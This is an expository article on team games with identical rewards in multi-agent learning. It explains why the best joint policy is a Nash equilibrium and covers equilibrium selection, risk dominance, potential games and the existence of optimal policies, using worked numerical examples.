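# Team games with identical rewards: why the best joint policy is an equilibrium, and what that leaves unsolved in multi-agent learning

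## What is a team game, and what is an equilibrium in one?

A team game is one in which all players receive the same reward as each other in every outcome. A "game" here is any situation in which the result for one decision-maker depends on what others choose. For example, pilots who plan their own routes but care only about the profit of the airline they all fly for are playing a team game. Economists began to study team games in the 1950s, and machine-learning researchers now use them to train groups of programs on a common task. The field's basic result, which Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2022) date to the 1970s in *For Learning in Symmetric Teams, Local Optima are Global Nash Equilibria*, is that the best joint plan in such a game is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no player can do better by changing its own part alone. They also warn that this result helps only players who can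 find the best plan, which is hard to do in a game of any complexity.

### Choosing once

The simplest setting is a one-shot game, which game theorists call a normal-form game. It has agents numbered 1 to n, and each agent i has a finite set of actions. All agents choose at the same time, without seeing one another's choices. Their choices form a joint action a = (a₁, …, aₙ), and a reward function assigns each agent a number for every joint action. In general, these numbers differ between agents. *Multiagent Systems* (Shoham and Leyton-Brown, 2009), a standard textbook, calls a game "common-payoff" when, for each joint action, all agents receive the same number. A single function R(a) then gives every agent's reward.

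In a simple team game, two agents each choose A or B. Each receives 10 if both choose A, 7 if both choose B, and nothing if they choose differently.

| | Agent 2 plays A | Agent 2 plays B |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 plays A** | 10 | 0 |
| **Agent 1 plays B** | 0 | 7 |

Each cell needs only one number, because both agents receive it.

A policy is an agent's rule for choosing. A deterministic policy picks one action for certain, while a randomised policy πᵢ gives each action a probability πᵢ(aᵢ). (Game theorists say "pure" and "mixed strategy".) A joint policy π = (π₁, …, πₙ) lists one policy for each agent. Unless someone supplies the agents with a common signal, they randomise independently, as if each tossed a private coin, so the probability of a joint action is the product of the separate probabilities. The shared value of a joint policy is the reward it earns on average:

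J(π) = Σₐ π₁(a₁) × … × πₙ(aₙ) × R(a)

In the table above, let p be the probability that agent 1 plays A and q the probability that agent 2 does. Then

J(p, q) = 10pq + 7(1 − p)(1 − q)

With two fair coins, p = q = ½, the agents mismatch half the time and J is 4.25. If both watched a single coin and played A on heads and B on tails, they would never mismatch and would earn 8.5 on average. Agents tossing separate coins cannot reproduce that behaviour with any choice of p and q.

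### Best responses and Nash equilibrium

When every other agent's policy is fixed, the remaining agent faces an ordinary maximisation problem, and any policy that solves it is a best response to the others. Suppose agent 2 plays A with probability q. If q = 0.3, agent 1 earns 10 × 0.3 = 3 on average by playing A and 7 × 0.7 = 4.9 by playing B, so the best response is B, even though the largest reward in the table is in the A row. If q = 0.5, agent 1 earns 5 by playing A and 3.5 by playing B, so the best response is A. The best response switches where 10q = 7(1 − q), at q = 7/17, or about 0.41. At that point agent 1 earns the same average reward from either action or any mixture of them, so every policy of agent 1 is a best response.

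A best response presupposes that the agent knows what the others will do, and usually it does not. For that reason Shoham and Leyton-Brown decline to treat the idea, on its own, as an account of how a game will be played. Nash equilibrium closes the loop by asking that the condition hold for everybody at once. A joint policy π* is a Nash equilibrium if, for every agent i and every alternative policy πᵢ,

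J(πᵢ*, π₋ᵢ*) ≥ J(πᵢ, π₋ᵢ*)

where π₋ᵢ* stands for the equilibrium policies of all agents other than i. In a general game each agent would have its own value Jᵢ in this inequality; in a team game J is the same function for all of them.

The inequality allows ties, so an agent may have other policies that do equally well, as long as none does better. If every agent would do worse by switching alone, the equilibrium is called strict. The inequality only covers one agent switching at a time, so a joint policy can be an equilibrium even when two agents could gain by switching together. The small game above therefore has more than one equilibrium, and they are not equally good.

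*Simultaneous AlphaZero* (2025), a paper on planning in games with simultaneous moves, uses the Nash gap, a common measure of how far a joint policy is from equilibrium. The Nash gap adds up the most each agent could gain by deviating alone, so it is zero exactly when the joint policy is an equilibrium. With the two fair coins, either agent alone could raise the value from 4.25 to 5 by always playing A, so the Nash gap is 0.75 + 0.75 = 1.5. An ε-Nash equilibrium is a joint policy from which no agent can gain more than ε by deviating alone.

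In a team game, a joint policy is best, or team-optimal, if no other allowed joint policy has a higher J. Games with separate rewards have no equally simple definition. Shoham and Leyton-Brown point out that multiplying one player's payoffs by 1,000 leaves that player's preferences unchanged but can change which outcome has the highest total. Game theorists instead use Pareto optimality, which means that no player can gain without another losing, but many very different outcomes may satisfy this condition. When all agents receive the same reward, every Pareto-optimal joint policy achieves the maximum of J.

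### What a shared reward removes

The prisoner's dilemma is the best-known case in which individual and joint interests part. In the textbook's version, two colleagues share a network connection. Each can run correct software, which slows down when the network is congested (C), or defective software, which does not (D). If both run C, each suffers a delay of 1 millisecond; if both run D, 3 milliseconds. If only one runs D, that colleague has no delay and the other waits 4. Written as negative rewards, with the row player's first:

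| | C | D |
|---|---|---|
| **C** | −1, −1 | −4, 0 |
| **D** | 0, −4 | −3, −3 |

If the other player chooses C, a player earns 0 by choosing D and −1 by choosing C. If the other player chooses D, the payoffs are −3 for D and −4 for C. D is the best response in both cases, so the only equilibrium is for both to run the defective software, and both then wait three times as long as they would if both chose C. Talking beforehand doesn't help, since each would still gain by breaking an agreement to choose C.

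The trouble is that a colleague who switches from C to D while the other stays with C cuts their own delay by 1 millisecond but adds 3 to the other's. If each colleague instead cares about the total delay, the table becomes a team game with a shared reward of −2 when both run C, −4 when they differ and −6 when both run D. The same switch now lowers the switcher's own reward from −2 to −4, and C is the best response whether the other runs C or D.

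A shared reward also rules out a milder kind of conflict. In Battle of the Sexes, a couple would rather see either of two films together than go to separate ones, but one prefers the first film and the other the second. The payoffs are 2 and 1 at the first film, 1 and 2 at the second, and 0 for both if they go separately. This disagreement over which film to see cannot arise in the 10/7/0 game, because both agents rank the outcomes the same way.

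Players with identical rewards still have to coordinate. Shoham and Leyton-Brown illustrate this with two drivers who approach each other in a country without traffic rules. Both earn 1 if they keep to the same side, left or right, and 0 otherwise. Neither has any reason to mislead the other, but neither can tell from the payoffs which side to take. Chu and Halpern (2018), in *On the NP-Completeness of Finding an Optimal Strategy in Games*, write that in many distributed computing problems a designer programs all the machines to serve one goal, so strategy in the adversarial sense hardly matters and coordination becomes crucial.

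### Games played over many steps

Most tasks of interest last longer than one move. A Markov team game adds a finite set of states, which describe the situation the agents are in. At each step t all agents see the current state sₜ and choose their actions; they receive the common reward R(sₜ, aₜ); and the game moves to a next state with probability P(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ). The reward and these probabilities depend only on the current state and joint action, which is what the word "Markov" refers to. The model is the common-reward case of the stochastic game, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953. Its one-agent version is the Markov decision process, the standard model of reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards by trial and error. (When each agent sees only its own partial observations, the model becomes a Dec-POMDP, a decentralised partially observable Markov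 decision process, and the definition of a policy has to change.)

Rewards now arrive in a stream, and a discount factor γ, at least 0 and below 1, weights the later ones less:

J(π) = E[ R(s₀, a₀) + γ R(s₁, a₁) + γ² R(s₂, a₂) + … ]

The expectation E averages over the starting state, the agents' random choices and the random transitions. If every reward is at most M in absolute value, the discounted sum is at most M/(1 − γ) in absolute value, so J is finite.

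Suppose the agents repeat the 10/7/0 game forever with γ = 0.9. If both always play A, J = 10 + 9 + 8.1 + … = 100. Now suppose there is a second state, in which the machine is jammed. A mismatch leads to this state for one step, during which every joint action earns 0, and then play resumes. A pair that mismatches once at the start and then always plays A earns 0 + 0 + 0.81 × 100 = 81. The mismatch reduces the return by 19, nearly twice the loss of 10 in the one-shot game, because it also affects which state comes next.

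A policy can depend on everything that has happened so far. *High-Probability Nash Regret for Decentralized Learning in Markov α-Potential Games* (2026) defines a stationary policy as one where the probability of an action depends only on the current state and, for a given state, is the same at every time step. Agent i's stationary policy, written πᵢ(aᵢ | s), is a table of probabilities with one row for each state.

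In an equilibrium in stationary policies, no agent can gain by deviating to any other policy, including one that depends on the history of play. When the other agents' stationary policies are fixed, they become part of the environment, and the remaining agent faces a Markov decision process. Yang and Wang (2020), in *An Overview of Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning from Game Theoretical Perspective*, cite the standard result that every such process with finitely many states and actions has an optimal policy that is both stationary and deterministic. Remembering past states and actions therefore gives the deviating agent no advantage over looking only at the present state.

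Definitions of equilibrium in these games differ in the starting states they consider. *High-Probability Nash Regret* requires that no agent can gain by deviating when play begins from a given distribution over starting states. Yang and Wang use a stronger definition, the Markov perfect equilibrium, in which no agent can gain by deviating, whatever state play begins in. Under the weaker definition, agents can be in equilibrium even if their policies choose bad actions in states they never reach. The weaker definition fits J naturally because J also averages over starting states.

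Treating each complete contingency plan as a single action also turns a many-step game into a one-shot game. Emmons and colleagues use this conversion to apply results from one setting to the other. However, the payoff table grows exponentially with the number of steps.

### Where the idea comes from, and its many names

Team theory began with the study of firms and other organisations. In *Elements for a Theory of Teams*, Marschak (1955) wanted to analyse organisations with the new tools of game theory, statistics and communication theory. He started with the team, which he considered a particularly simple form of organisation. Radner and Marschak (1955) circulated a discussion paper the same year, which appeared in a statistics journal in 1962 as "Team Decision Problems", under Roy Radner's name. *Economic Theory of Teams* (Marschak and Radner, 1972) defines a team as "an organization the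 members of which have only common interests" (quoted in *Economic Analysis of Teams*, 2006).

Economists were interested in these teams because of the role information plays in them. Radner (2018), in an entry for *The New Palgrave Dictionary of Economics*, describes team members who share interests and beliefs but control different decisions and may know different things. The theory is about who should decide what, who should know what, and which decision rules are efficient given those arrangements. Radner places it between single-person decision theory and game theory.

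Control engineers took up the same model for systems such as power grids and communication networks, where no central computer has all the information. Gupta, Yüksel and colleagues call Radner's 1962 paper seminal for this field. The original theory dealt with one-time decisions, so engineers had to extend it to systems that change over time, in which one member's action can affect what another later observes. According to *Dynamic Team Theory of Stochastic Differential Decision Systems* (2013), one approach is to look for conditions under which such a problem is equivalent to a one-shot problem.

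Researchers in artificial intelligence came to team games through planning. In *Planning, Learning and Coordination in Multiagent Decision Processes*, Boutilier (1996) asked how far single-agent methods carry over to several agents, using "multiagent Markov decision processes", in which all agents have the same utility function. Claus and Boutilier, in *The Dynamics of Reinforcement Learning in Cooperative Multiagent Systems*, then studied agents that must learn to coordinate by trial and error. Much current work on cooperative reinforcement learning still gives all agents the same reward. Assistance games, which model a robot helping a person, do too. The robot's payoff is by definition the person's, though the robot must learn what that payoff is.

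Different fields have different names for a team game. It can be called a common-payoff game, pure coordination game, identical-interest game, fully cooperative game or multi-agent MDP, with small differences in usage. Yang and Wang use "identical-interest" for a wider class, which includes agents with different rewards who jointly pursue the average. They also note that some writers require only the agents' expected rewards to be equal, so noise can give them different amounts at a given moment. The definition of J does not change, because J is itself an expectation. Yang and Wang also describe team members as interchangeable, but equal rewards do not require this. For example, a crane operator and a lorry driver who receive the same bonus play a team game, even though they do different jobs.

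The words "cooperative" and "team" can mislead because their meanings vary. Game theorists call a theory "non-cooperative" when each player chooses separately and no coalition can act as a unit. In that sense, Nash equilibrium belongs to non-cooperative theory even when the players' interests coincide, but machine-learning researchers call such a game cooperative because the rewards are equal. Economists after Marschak and Radner often use "team" more loosely. Bengt Holmström's 1982 definition requires only that the members' productive inputs be related, so each member may still prefer that the others do the work.

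Control theorists have their own terms for the best joint policy and for an equilibrium. *Team and Person-by-Person Optimality Conditions of Differential Decision Systems* (2013) calls a set of strategies team-optimal if it maximises the common payoff over all the members' strategies together, and person-by-person optimal if no single member can improve the payoff while the others keep their strategies fixed. A person-by-person optimal set of strategies is a Nash equilibrium.

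## Why is the best joint policy an equilibrium, and why is the converse false?

Every team-optimal joint policy is a Nash equilibrium. The proof takes a few lines and only compares numbers. The converse is false. In the 10/7/0 game, both agents playing B is an equilibrium, although both playing A earns more.

### The proof

Let Π be the set of joint policies that the agents may use, and suppose that π* = (π₁*, …, πₙ*) has the highest shared value in Π, so that J(π*) ≥ J(π) for every π in Π. (The next section deals with when such a maximum exists.)

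1. Take any agent i and any other policy πᵢ open to it.
2. Suppose agent i switches to πᵢ while the others keep their parts of π*. The team now plays (πᵢ, π₋ᵢ*).
3. This new joint policy also belongs to Π, and π* has the highest value in Π, so J(πᵢ, π₋ᵢ*) ≤ J(π*).
4. J is agent i's own value, so agent i has not gained by switching.
5. The same holds for every agent and every alternative policy, so no agent can gain by switching alone. That is the definition of a Nash equilibrium.

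Yongacoglu, Arslan and Yüksel (2019), in *Decentralized Learning for Optimality in Stochastic Dynamic Teams and Games*, call it "immediate" that the best joint policy is an equilibrium, but the result depends on two premises, and each can fail.

Step 4 requires all agents to maximise the same J. The prisoner's dilemma does not meet this condition, because each of the two colleagues minimises their own delay instead of the total. The best outcome for the two together is therefore not an equilibrium.

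Equal rewards at every step do not guarantee a common J, so Yongacoglu and colleagues also require the agents of a team to have the same discount factor. Suppose two agents each receive 2 if they both wait one step, but either can end the game at once, and then both receive 1. An agent with a discount factor of 0.9 values waiting at 1.8 and prefers to wait, while an agent with a discount factor of 0.4 values it at 0.8 and ends the game.

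J is an expectation, so the agents must also agree on the probabilities. *Potential Games*, a set of MIT lecture slides (Yildiz, 2024), gives an example with two states. In one state both players earn 1 if their actions match, and in the other both earn 1 if their actions differ. Player 1 is certain of the first state and player 2 of the second. Although their rewards are always equal, player 1 tries to match and player 2 tries not to, so no deterministic pair of actions satisfies both.

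In another respect the premise asks for more than the proof needs. Step 4 works whenever π* maximises each agent's own value, even if the agents disagree about everything else. Christianos, Papoudakis and Albrecht (2022), in *Pareto Actor-Critic for Equilibrium Selection in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, call a game "no-conflict" if the same joint policies are best for every agent. Their example is the stag hunt, named after a story in Rousseau about hunters who can catch a stag only together:

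| | A (stag) | B (hare) |
|---|---|---|
| **A (stag)** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **B (hare)** | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

Both agents like (A, A) best, so it is an equilibrium by the same five steps. Their rewards are not identical, since a hunter who goes for hare alone earns 3 while the other earns nothing.

Step 3 requires Π to contain every joint policy that one agent can reach by changing its own part. If all agents must run the same policy, Π excludes most of these joint policies. A later section covers what remains of the theorem in that case.

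In a team game, a joint policy that maximizes J is an equilibrium, so the proof needs no fixed-point theorem. John Nash used one to show that every finite game has an equilibrium. Such a theorem guarantees that a continuous map of a suitable set into itself maps some point to itself, and Nash built a map whose fixed points are the equilibria. In a general game, one player's improvement can be another's loss, so there may be no single quantity like J whose maximum is an equilibrium.

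The argument in steps 1 to 4 also applies to any group of agents who change their policies together, provided Π allows such changes. π* does at least as well as the new joint policy, so no group can gain by switching. Game theorists call an equilibrium with this property strong. The equilibrium of the prisoner's dilemma is not strong, since both colleagues gain if both switch to the correct software.

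### Why an optimum needs no randomness

In a one-shot game with finitely many actions, the agents can always reach the highest J without randomising. Hold the other agents' policies fixed and write J(aᵢ, π₋ᵢ) for the average reward when agent i plays aᵢ for certain. Then

J(πᵢ, π₋ᵢ) = Σ πᵢ(aᵢ) × J(aᵢ, π₋ᵢ)

where the sum runs over agent i's actions. J is linear in agent i's probabilities: it is a weighted average of the numbers J(aᵢ, π₋ᵢ), and a weighted average never exceeds its largest term. Agent i can therefore replace a randomised policy by a single best action without lowering J.

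If the agents switch to deterministic best responses one after another, J never falls, and after one round every agent's policy is deterministic. For example, if two agents in the 10/7/0 game each choose an action by flipping a fair coin, J starts at 4.25. Agent 1's best response is A, which raises J to 5. Agent 2 now earns 10 with A and 0 with B, so it also chooses A, and J rises to 10. If the agents start from an optimum, J cannot rise and does not fall, so they finish at a deterministic optimum.

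This works only if the agents take turns. If each plays A with probability 7/17, both are indifferent between their actions. If both then picked an action at the same time, one might pick A and the other B, and they would earn nothing.

The highest J in a one-shot team game is therefore the largest number in the reward table. When there are ties, some optimal joint policies may still randomise. For example, if the reward does not depend on agent 2's action, agent 2 can choose by coin toss without lowering J.

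A shared random signal does not raise the maximum either. With a signal, the agents can produce any probability distribution μ over joint actions, but its value, Σ μ(a) R(a), is still a weighted average of the numbers in the table. The pair earned 8.5 by watching a common coin, which is less than the 10 they earn by always playing A. Chu and Halpern observe that the best deterministic joint strategy is also a correlated equilibrium, the kind of equilibrium that a shared signal makes possible.

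Signals can help players more when their interests conflict. In Battle of the Sexes, a couple who let one coin choose the film get 1.5 each on average, while either film alone gives them unequal payoffs. Agents with identical rewards get equal payoffs from every outcome, so a signal helps them only if they cannot otherwise agree on a best joint action.

### The three equilibria of the running game

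A joint policy is an equilibrium if no agent can increase J by changing only its own policy. With two agents, J is like the height of a landscape where agent 1 can move only east or west and agent 2 only north or south. A point is an equilibrium if no point on the east–west or north–south line through it is higher. There may still be higher ground diagonally, which the agents can reach only if both move.

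With one agent, an equilibrium is the same thing as an optimum, because the agent can reach every possible policy by changing its own. Leonardos, Overman and colleagues (2021) note in *Global Convergence of Multi-Agent Policy Gradient in Markov Potential Games* that all of a single agent's optimal policies have the same value, whereas equilibria among several agents can have different values.

The 10/7/0 game is small enough to solve completely. As before, p and q are the probabilities that agents 1 and 2 play A, and agent 1's best response switches at q = 7/17. There are therefore three cases, with q above, below or equal to 7/17.

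- If q is above 7/17, agent 1's only best response is p = 1. Agent 2's best response to p = 1 is q = 1. Both play A and earn 10.
- If q is below 7/17, agent 1's only best response is p = 0. Agent 2's best response to p = 0 is q = 0. Both play B and earn 7.
- If q equals 7/17, agent 1 is indifferent. Agent 2 is willing to randomise only if it is indifferent too, and by symmetry that requires p = 7/17. Each agent then earns 10 × 7/17 = 70/17, or about 4.12.

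Rewriting J makes the shape of the landscape easier to see:

J(p, q) = 70/17 + 17 × (p − 7/17) × (q − 7/17)

If either probability equals 7/17, the product is zero, and the other agent's probability has no effect on J. J rises if both agents move away from 7/17 in the same direction and falls if they move in opposite directions. The randomised equilibrium is therefore a saddle point of J, not a local maximum.

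| Equilibrium | J | J if one agent alone switches to the other action |
|---|---|---|
| Both play A | 10 | 0 |
| Both play B | 7 | 0 |
| Each plays A with probability 7/17 | 70/17 ≈ 4.12 | 70/17, whichever action it chooses |

In the randomised equilibrium, the agents play A, the better action, less than half the time. Agent 2's probabilities have to make agent 1 indifferent between the two actions, so agent 2 must play A less often to offset its larger reward. The equilibrium also earns less than the 4.25 the agents would get by each flipping a fair coin, which is not an equilibrium. A Nash gap of zero therefore doesn't show how good a joint policy is, and a joint policy with a positive gap can be better than one with a gap of zero.

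*Long-run behavior of games with many players* (Miękisz, 2019) compares players with particles on a grid. The particles are in a ground state when no local change can lower their energy, even one that moves many particles at once. A Nash equilibrium only has to resist changes by one player, so (A, A) and (B, B) can both be equilibria of a two-player game when only (A, A) corresponds to a ground state. Miękisz therefore suggests viewing the ground state as a stricter version of Nash equilibrium. The team optimum is stricter in the same way, since no group of players can raise the shared reward by changing their policies together.

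### How much worse an equilibrium can be

The loss from settling on B in the running game is 3 out of 10. Yongacoglu and colleagues give an example in which the loss has no upper limit. Two agents repeat the same one-shot game forever, each choosing action 1 or 2 at every step, with a discount factor β. Their example uses costs. Written as rewards, with a any positive number, it is:

| | Agent 2 plays 1 | Agent 2 plays 2 |
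|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 plays 1** | −a | −a − 1 |
| **Agent 1 plays 2** | −a − 1 | a |

If both always play 1, each receives −a at every step. An agent that switches alone receives −a − 1, so playing 1 forever is an equilibrium. If both always play 2, each receives a, the most the table offers. The difference is 2a per step, and its discounted sum is

2a + 2aβ + 2aβ² + … = 2a/(1 − β)

With a = 10 and β = 0.9, the gap is 200. It grows without bound as a increases or as β approaches 1.

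The gap grows with β because the agents collect more rewards. The effect of a is more than a change of units, since the bad equilibrium can lose almost all of the achievable reward even when all rewards are rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. Adding a + 1 to every entry and dividing by 2a + 1 does this without changing any agent's preferences. A mismatch then gives 0, the good equilibrium gives 1 and the bad one gives 1/(2a + 1), which is 1/21 for a = 10 and shrinks towards zero as a grows.

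Each agent would also lose by switching alone, however large a is, even though the gain from switching together grows with a. If ties are allowed, the share can reach zero. In a game where the reward is 1 when both agents play A and 0 otherwise, two agents who always play B are in equilibrium and get no reward, because neither can change the reward alone. For this reason, Yongacoglu and colleagues do not consider it satisfactory for a designer to guarantee only that a system reaches some equilibrium.

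### Payoff dominance and risk dominance

When a game has several equilibria, game theorists look for reasons to expect one over the others. John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten proposed two criteria in *A General Theory of Equilibrium Selection in Games* (1988). One equilibrium payoff-dominates another if no player earns less in it and some player earns more. Risk dominance compares equilibria by how much the players could lose if they misjudge one another.

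In a game with two players, two actions each and two strict equilibria, the risk-dominant equilibrium is the one where the product of the two players' losses from deviating alone is larger. When the players' positions are symmetric, the risk-dominant action is the one that does better against a partner who is equally likely to play either action. *Playing it Safe* (2023) equivalently describes the risk-dominant action as one that is optimal for at least half of the beliefs a player could hold about the other.

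In the stag hunt, payoff dominance and risk dominance select different equilibria. (A, A), where both hunt stag, is payoff-dominant because each hunter gets 4, against 2 each at (B, B), where both hunt hare. A hunter who deviates alone loses 4 − 3 = 1 from (A, A) and 2 − 0 = 2 from (B, B). The product of the two hunters' losses is therefore 1 for (A, A) and 4 for (B, B), which makes (B, B) risk-dominant. Against a partner who is equally likely to hunt either animal, stag earns 2 on average and hare earns 2.5.

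van Damme and Carlsson (1993), in *Equilibrium selection in stag hunt games*, make the attraction of the safe choice vivid with a bet. You win $10,000 if another person accepts a similar bet, but lose $90,000 if that person declines. Both accepting is an equilibrium and better for both than both declining. They believe that many people would hesitate all the same, even after talking to the other person.

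In a team game with two agents and two actions, the criteria cannot disagree in this way. Suppose there are two strict equilibria. They must lie on a diagonal of the table, because two equilibria in the same row or column would each have to beat the other. Label the actions so that they are (A, A), worth x, and (B, B), worth y, and let u and v be the rewards for the two mismatches. An agent that leaves an equilibrium alone lands on one of the mismatches, so the products are:

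- for (A, A): (x − u) × (x − v)
- for (B, B): (y − u) × (y − v)

All four differences are positive because the equilibria are strict. If x is larger than y, each factor in the product for (A, A) is larger than the matching factor for (B, B), so (A, A) is risk-dominant as well as payoff-dominant. In the running game the products are 100 and 49, and A is the best response whenever q is above 7/17, a range that covers about 59% of the possible beliefs.

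The proof works because it compares both equilibria with the same two mismatches. In the stag hunt, a mismatch gives the hare hunter 3 and the stag hunter nothing. With a shared reward, neither agent is safe in a mismatch. Suppose the two people in van Damme and Carlsson's bet shared their winnings and losses, so that a mismatch cost each of them $90,000. Against a partner equally likely to accept or decline, accepting would lose $40,000 on average and declining would lose $45,000, so accepting becomes the less risky choice.

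Even so, agents who reason separately may not reach the better equilibrium. In the running game, an agent does better with B if it believes its partner will play A with probability below 7/17, and nothing in the payoffs shows that this belief is wrong. One reply, which van Damme and Carlsson trace to the economist Thomas Schelling, is that players who know they would agree on the better equilibrium if they talked can reach it without talking. Van Damme and Carlsson object that this comes close to assuming that the group is rational, when the task was to explain the choice from each individual's reasoning. Harsanyi and Selten ranked payoff dominance above risk dominance although they knew that its justification was doubtful, and Harsanyi reversed the order in 1995.

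People may fail to choose an equilibrium even when it is both payoff-dominant and risk-dominant. In the two-by-two coordination experiment in *Why Do Experimental Subjects Choose an Equilibrium*, only half the subjects chose the action belonging to such an equilibrium. The experiment covers a single game, so it doesn't show how common such failures are.

The criteria can also disagree in larger team games. Suppose each of two agents has a third action, C, in the running game. If one plays A and the other C, both receive −20, and every other combination that includes C gives both 0. Both playing A is still an equilibrium and the best outcome. But against a partner who is equally likely to play any of the three actions, A now averages (10 + 0 − 20)/3, about −3.3, and B averages 7/3, about 2.3. Adding C, which neither agent has any reason to choose, makes the best equilibrium look like the risky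 one. Later sections show how this effect misleads agents that learn by trial and error.

Adding agents causes a different problem, because the versions of risk dominance stop agreeing with one another. *Coordination problems on networks revisited* (2021) notes that the concept has no trivial generalisation to many agents. Van Damme and Carlsson compared several theories of equilibrium selection on stag hunts and found that they coincide for two players but in general all differ for more than two. Harsanyi and Selten's own rule for such games has three steps:

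1. Each player supposes that the others will either all play A, with some probability z, or all play B.
2. Each player chooses a best response to that belief. An outside observer who regards every z between 0 and 1 as equally likely can then work out the probability that a player chooses A.
3. Every player responds to the observer's forecast, treating the others as independent. If all of them have the same best response, the equilibrium in which everyone plays it is risk-dominant.

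In a game with three agents, each receives 10 if all three play A, 9 if two do, 0 if one does and 7 if none does. All playing A and all playing B are both strict equilibria. If an agent believes that the other two both play A with probability z and both play B otherwise, it expects 10z from A and 9z + 7(1 − z) = 7 + 2z from B, so it chooses A only if z is above 7/8. An observer who treats each agent's z as uniformly distributed between 0 and 1 therefore forecasts that each agent plays A with probability 1/8. Against two others who do so independently, A earns about 2.1 on average and B earns 5.5. All playing B is therefore risk-dominant, even though all playing A gives a higher payoff.

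A different test gives the opposite answer in the same game. If each of the other two agents plays A with probability ½, playing A earns 7 on average and playing B earns 4. The tests disagree because three agents can miscoordinate in more ways than two. With two agents, leaving either equilibrium leads to the same outcomes. With three, the outcomes differ, and one agent leaving the A equilibrium lowers the team's reward by 1, while one leaving the B equilibrium lowers it by 7. *Evolutionary and asymptotic stability in symmetric multi-player games* gives another case, a three-player game in which a simple model of evolution reaches the risk-dominant strategy from a narrower range of starting points than the other strategy.

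### Potential games

Much of the proof survives when agents have different rewards, provided that one common function records what each of them gains by switching. Dov Monderer and Lloyd Shapley introduced the idea in 1996. Let uᵢ(a) be agent i's payoff for the joint action a. A game is a potential game if there is a function Φ such that, for every agent i, any two of its actions aᵢ and aᵢ′, and any actions a₋ᵢ of the others,

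uᵢ(aᵢ′, a₋ᵢ) − uᵢ(aᵢ, a₋ᵢ) = Φ(aᵢ′, a₋ᵢ) − Φ(aᵢ, a₋ᵢ)

A team game is a potential game whose potential is the shared reward itself.

If a joint action maximises Φ, no agent can raise Φ by switching alone. An agent's gain from switching equals the change in Φ, so no agent can raise its own payoff either, and the joint action is an equilibrium. The proof depends only on the sign of the change, so it also holds for ordinal potential games, in which Φ rises exactly when the switching agent's payoff rises, though perhaps by a different amount.

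The maximum of Φ need not be good for anyone, because Φ is not what the agents receive. The network version of the prisoner's dilemma has a potential. A colleague who switches from the correct software (C) to the defective one (D) gains 1 whatever the other does, so Φ can count how many colleagues run D. Its maximum is at (D, D), where each colleague waits 3 milliseconds, while at its minimum, (C, C), each would wait only 1.

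Yildiz gives a formula that shows where the harm goes. Each agent's payoff equals the potential plus a term that depends only on the other agents' actions:

uᵢ(a) = Φ(a) + dᵢ(a₋ᵢ)

For the two colleagues, the extra term dᵢ is −1 if the other runs C and −5 if the other runs D. When one colleague switches to D, Φ rises by 1 for both, but the other colleague's extra term falls by 4, so the other loses 3 overall. The switching colleague's own extra term stays the same, so that loss does not affect the decision. In a team game the extra term is zero, and the potential includes every effect of an agent's choice on the others.

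The equilibrium that maximises the potential may not be the best one for the players. The stag hunt has a potential of 1 at the stag equilibrium (A, A), 2 at the hare equilibrium (B, B) and 0 at the mismatches. The hare equilibrium therefore maximises the potential, although both hunters prefer the stag equilibrium. The hare equilibrium is also risk-dominant, and Miękisz shows that with two players and two actions the risk-dominant equilibrium always has the larger potential. In a team game of this size the potential is the reward, so this gives a second proof that the better of two strict equilibria is risk-dominant.

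According to Yildiz, a potential game has the same deterministic equilibria as the team game in which every agent receives Φ. Sandholm (2009), in *Decompositions and Potentials for Normal Form Games*, proves that any game splits into component games that the agents play simultaneously, each with its own set of "active" players, whose choices influence the payoffs. The original game has a potential exactly when all the active players in each component have identical payoffs, and the potential is then the sum of these shared payoffs across components. The prisoner's dilemma has two such components, one for each colleague. Each colleague receives 1 for running D in the component where they are active, and the other colleague, who is inactive there, bears the harm.

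Yildiz also gives a test for whether a game has a potential. Two agents take turns switching actions until they return to where they began, which takes four moves. For the game to have a potential, the gains that the agents make from their own moves must add up to zero on every such loop. For the two colleagues, the total is 1 + 1 − 1 − 1 = 0. In matching pennies, one player wins 1 from the other if two coins show the same side and loses 1 if they differ. In one direction around the loop, the player who moves gains 2 each time, so the total is 8 and the game has no potential. It has no deterministic equilibrium either.

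Leonardos and colleagues extend the same condition to games with many steps, applying it to policies and long-run values. In a Markov potential game, whenever one agent alone changes its policy, a single function, the potential, changes by the same amount as that agent's value. They prove that such a game always has a deterministic equilibrium. The proof starts from a joint policy that maximises the potential and makes the agents' policies deterministic one at a time, much as in the one-shot argument above.

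A Markov game can have a potential in every state and still have no potential overall. Leonardos and colleagues describe a game with two states in which agent A receives 2 in one state and agent B receives 2 in the other. Actions don't affect the immediate reward, so each state on its own is trivially a potential game. The game stays in the same state if the agents' actions match and changes state if they differ. In the state that rewards A, A tries to match and B tries not to, so the agents are playing matching pennies over where to go next. The game has no deterministic equilibrium and so no potential. This cannot happen in a Markov team game, because agents who receive the same reward in every state, and discount it equally, also agree about which states they want to reach.

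## When does a best joint policy exist?

The proof that a team-optimal joint policy is an equilibrium starts from a joint policy with the highest J, but some games have no such policy. A best joint policy always exists in a game with finitely many states and actions and discounted rewards. One standard proof uses compactness and works even when a designer restricts the agents' policies. The other treats the whole team as a single decision-maker, which gives a stronger result but requires all agents to see the state.

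### The extreme value theorem

The extreme value theorem, usually credited to Karl Weierstrass, states that a continuous function on a non-empty compact set has a maximum. A set is compact if every sequence in it has a subsequence that converges to a point of the set. In finite dimensions, a set is compact exactly when it is closed and bounded.

1. Let J* be the supremum of J, the smallest number that no allowed joint policy exceeds. Choose joint policies π¹, π², … in Π whose values approach J*.
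2. Since Π is compact, some subsequence converges to a joint policy π* in Π.
3. Since J is continuous, the values along this subsequence converge to J(π*).
4. The same values converge to J*, so J(π*) = J*, and π* is a best joint policy.

The theorem can fail if any premise is missing. The function f(x) = x has no maximum on the numbers from 0 up to but not including 1, because it would reach 1 only at the excluded point. It also has no maximum on the whole number line, where it grows without bound. A function that equals x below 1 and drops to 0 at x = 1 has no maximum even on the closed interval from 0 to 1.

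### Finite games

In a one-shot game with finitely many actions, agent i's policy is a list of non-negative probabilities that add up to 1. The set of all such lists, a probability simplex, is bounded because no probability exceeds 1, and closed because a limit of such lists is another such list. Π is a product of these simplices, so it is also closed and bounded. J is a sum of products of probabilities and rewards, so it is a polynomial in the probabilities and therefore continuous. By the theorem, a best joint policy exists.

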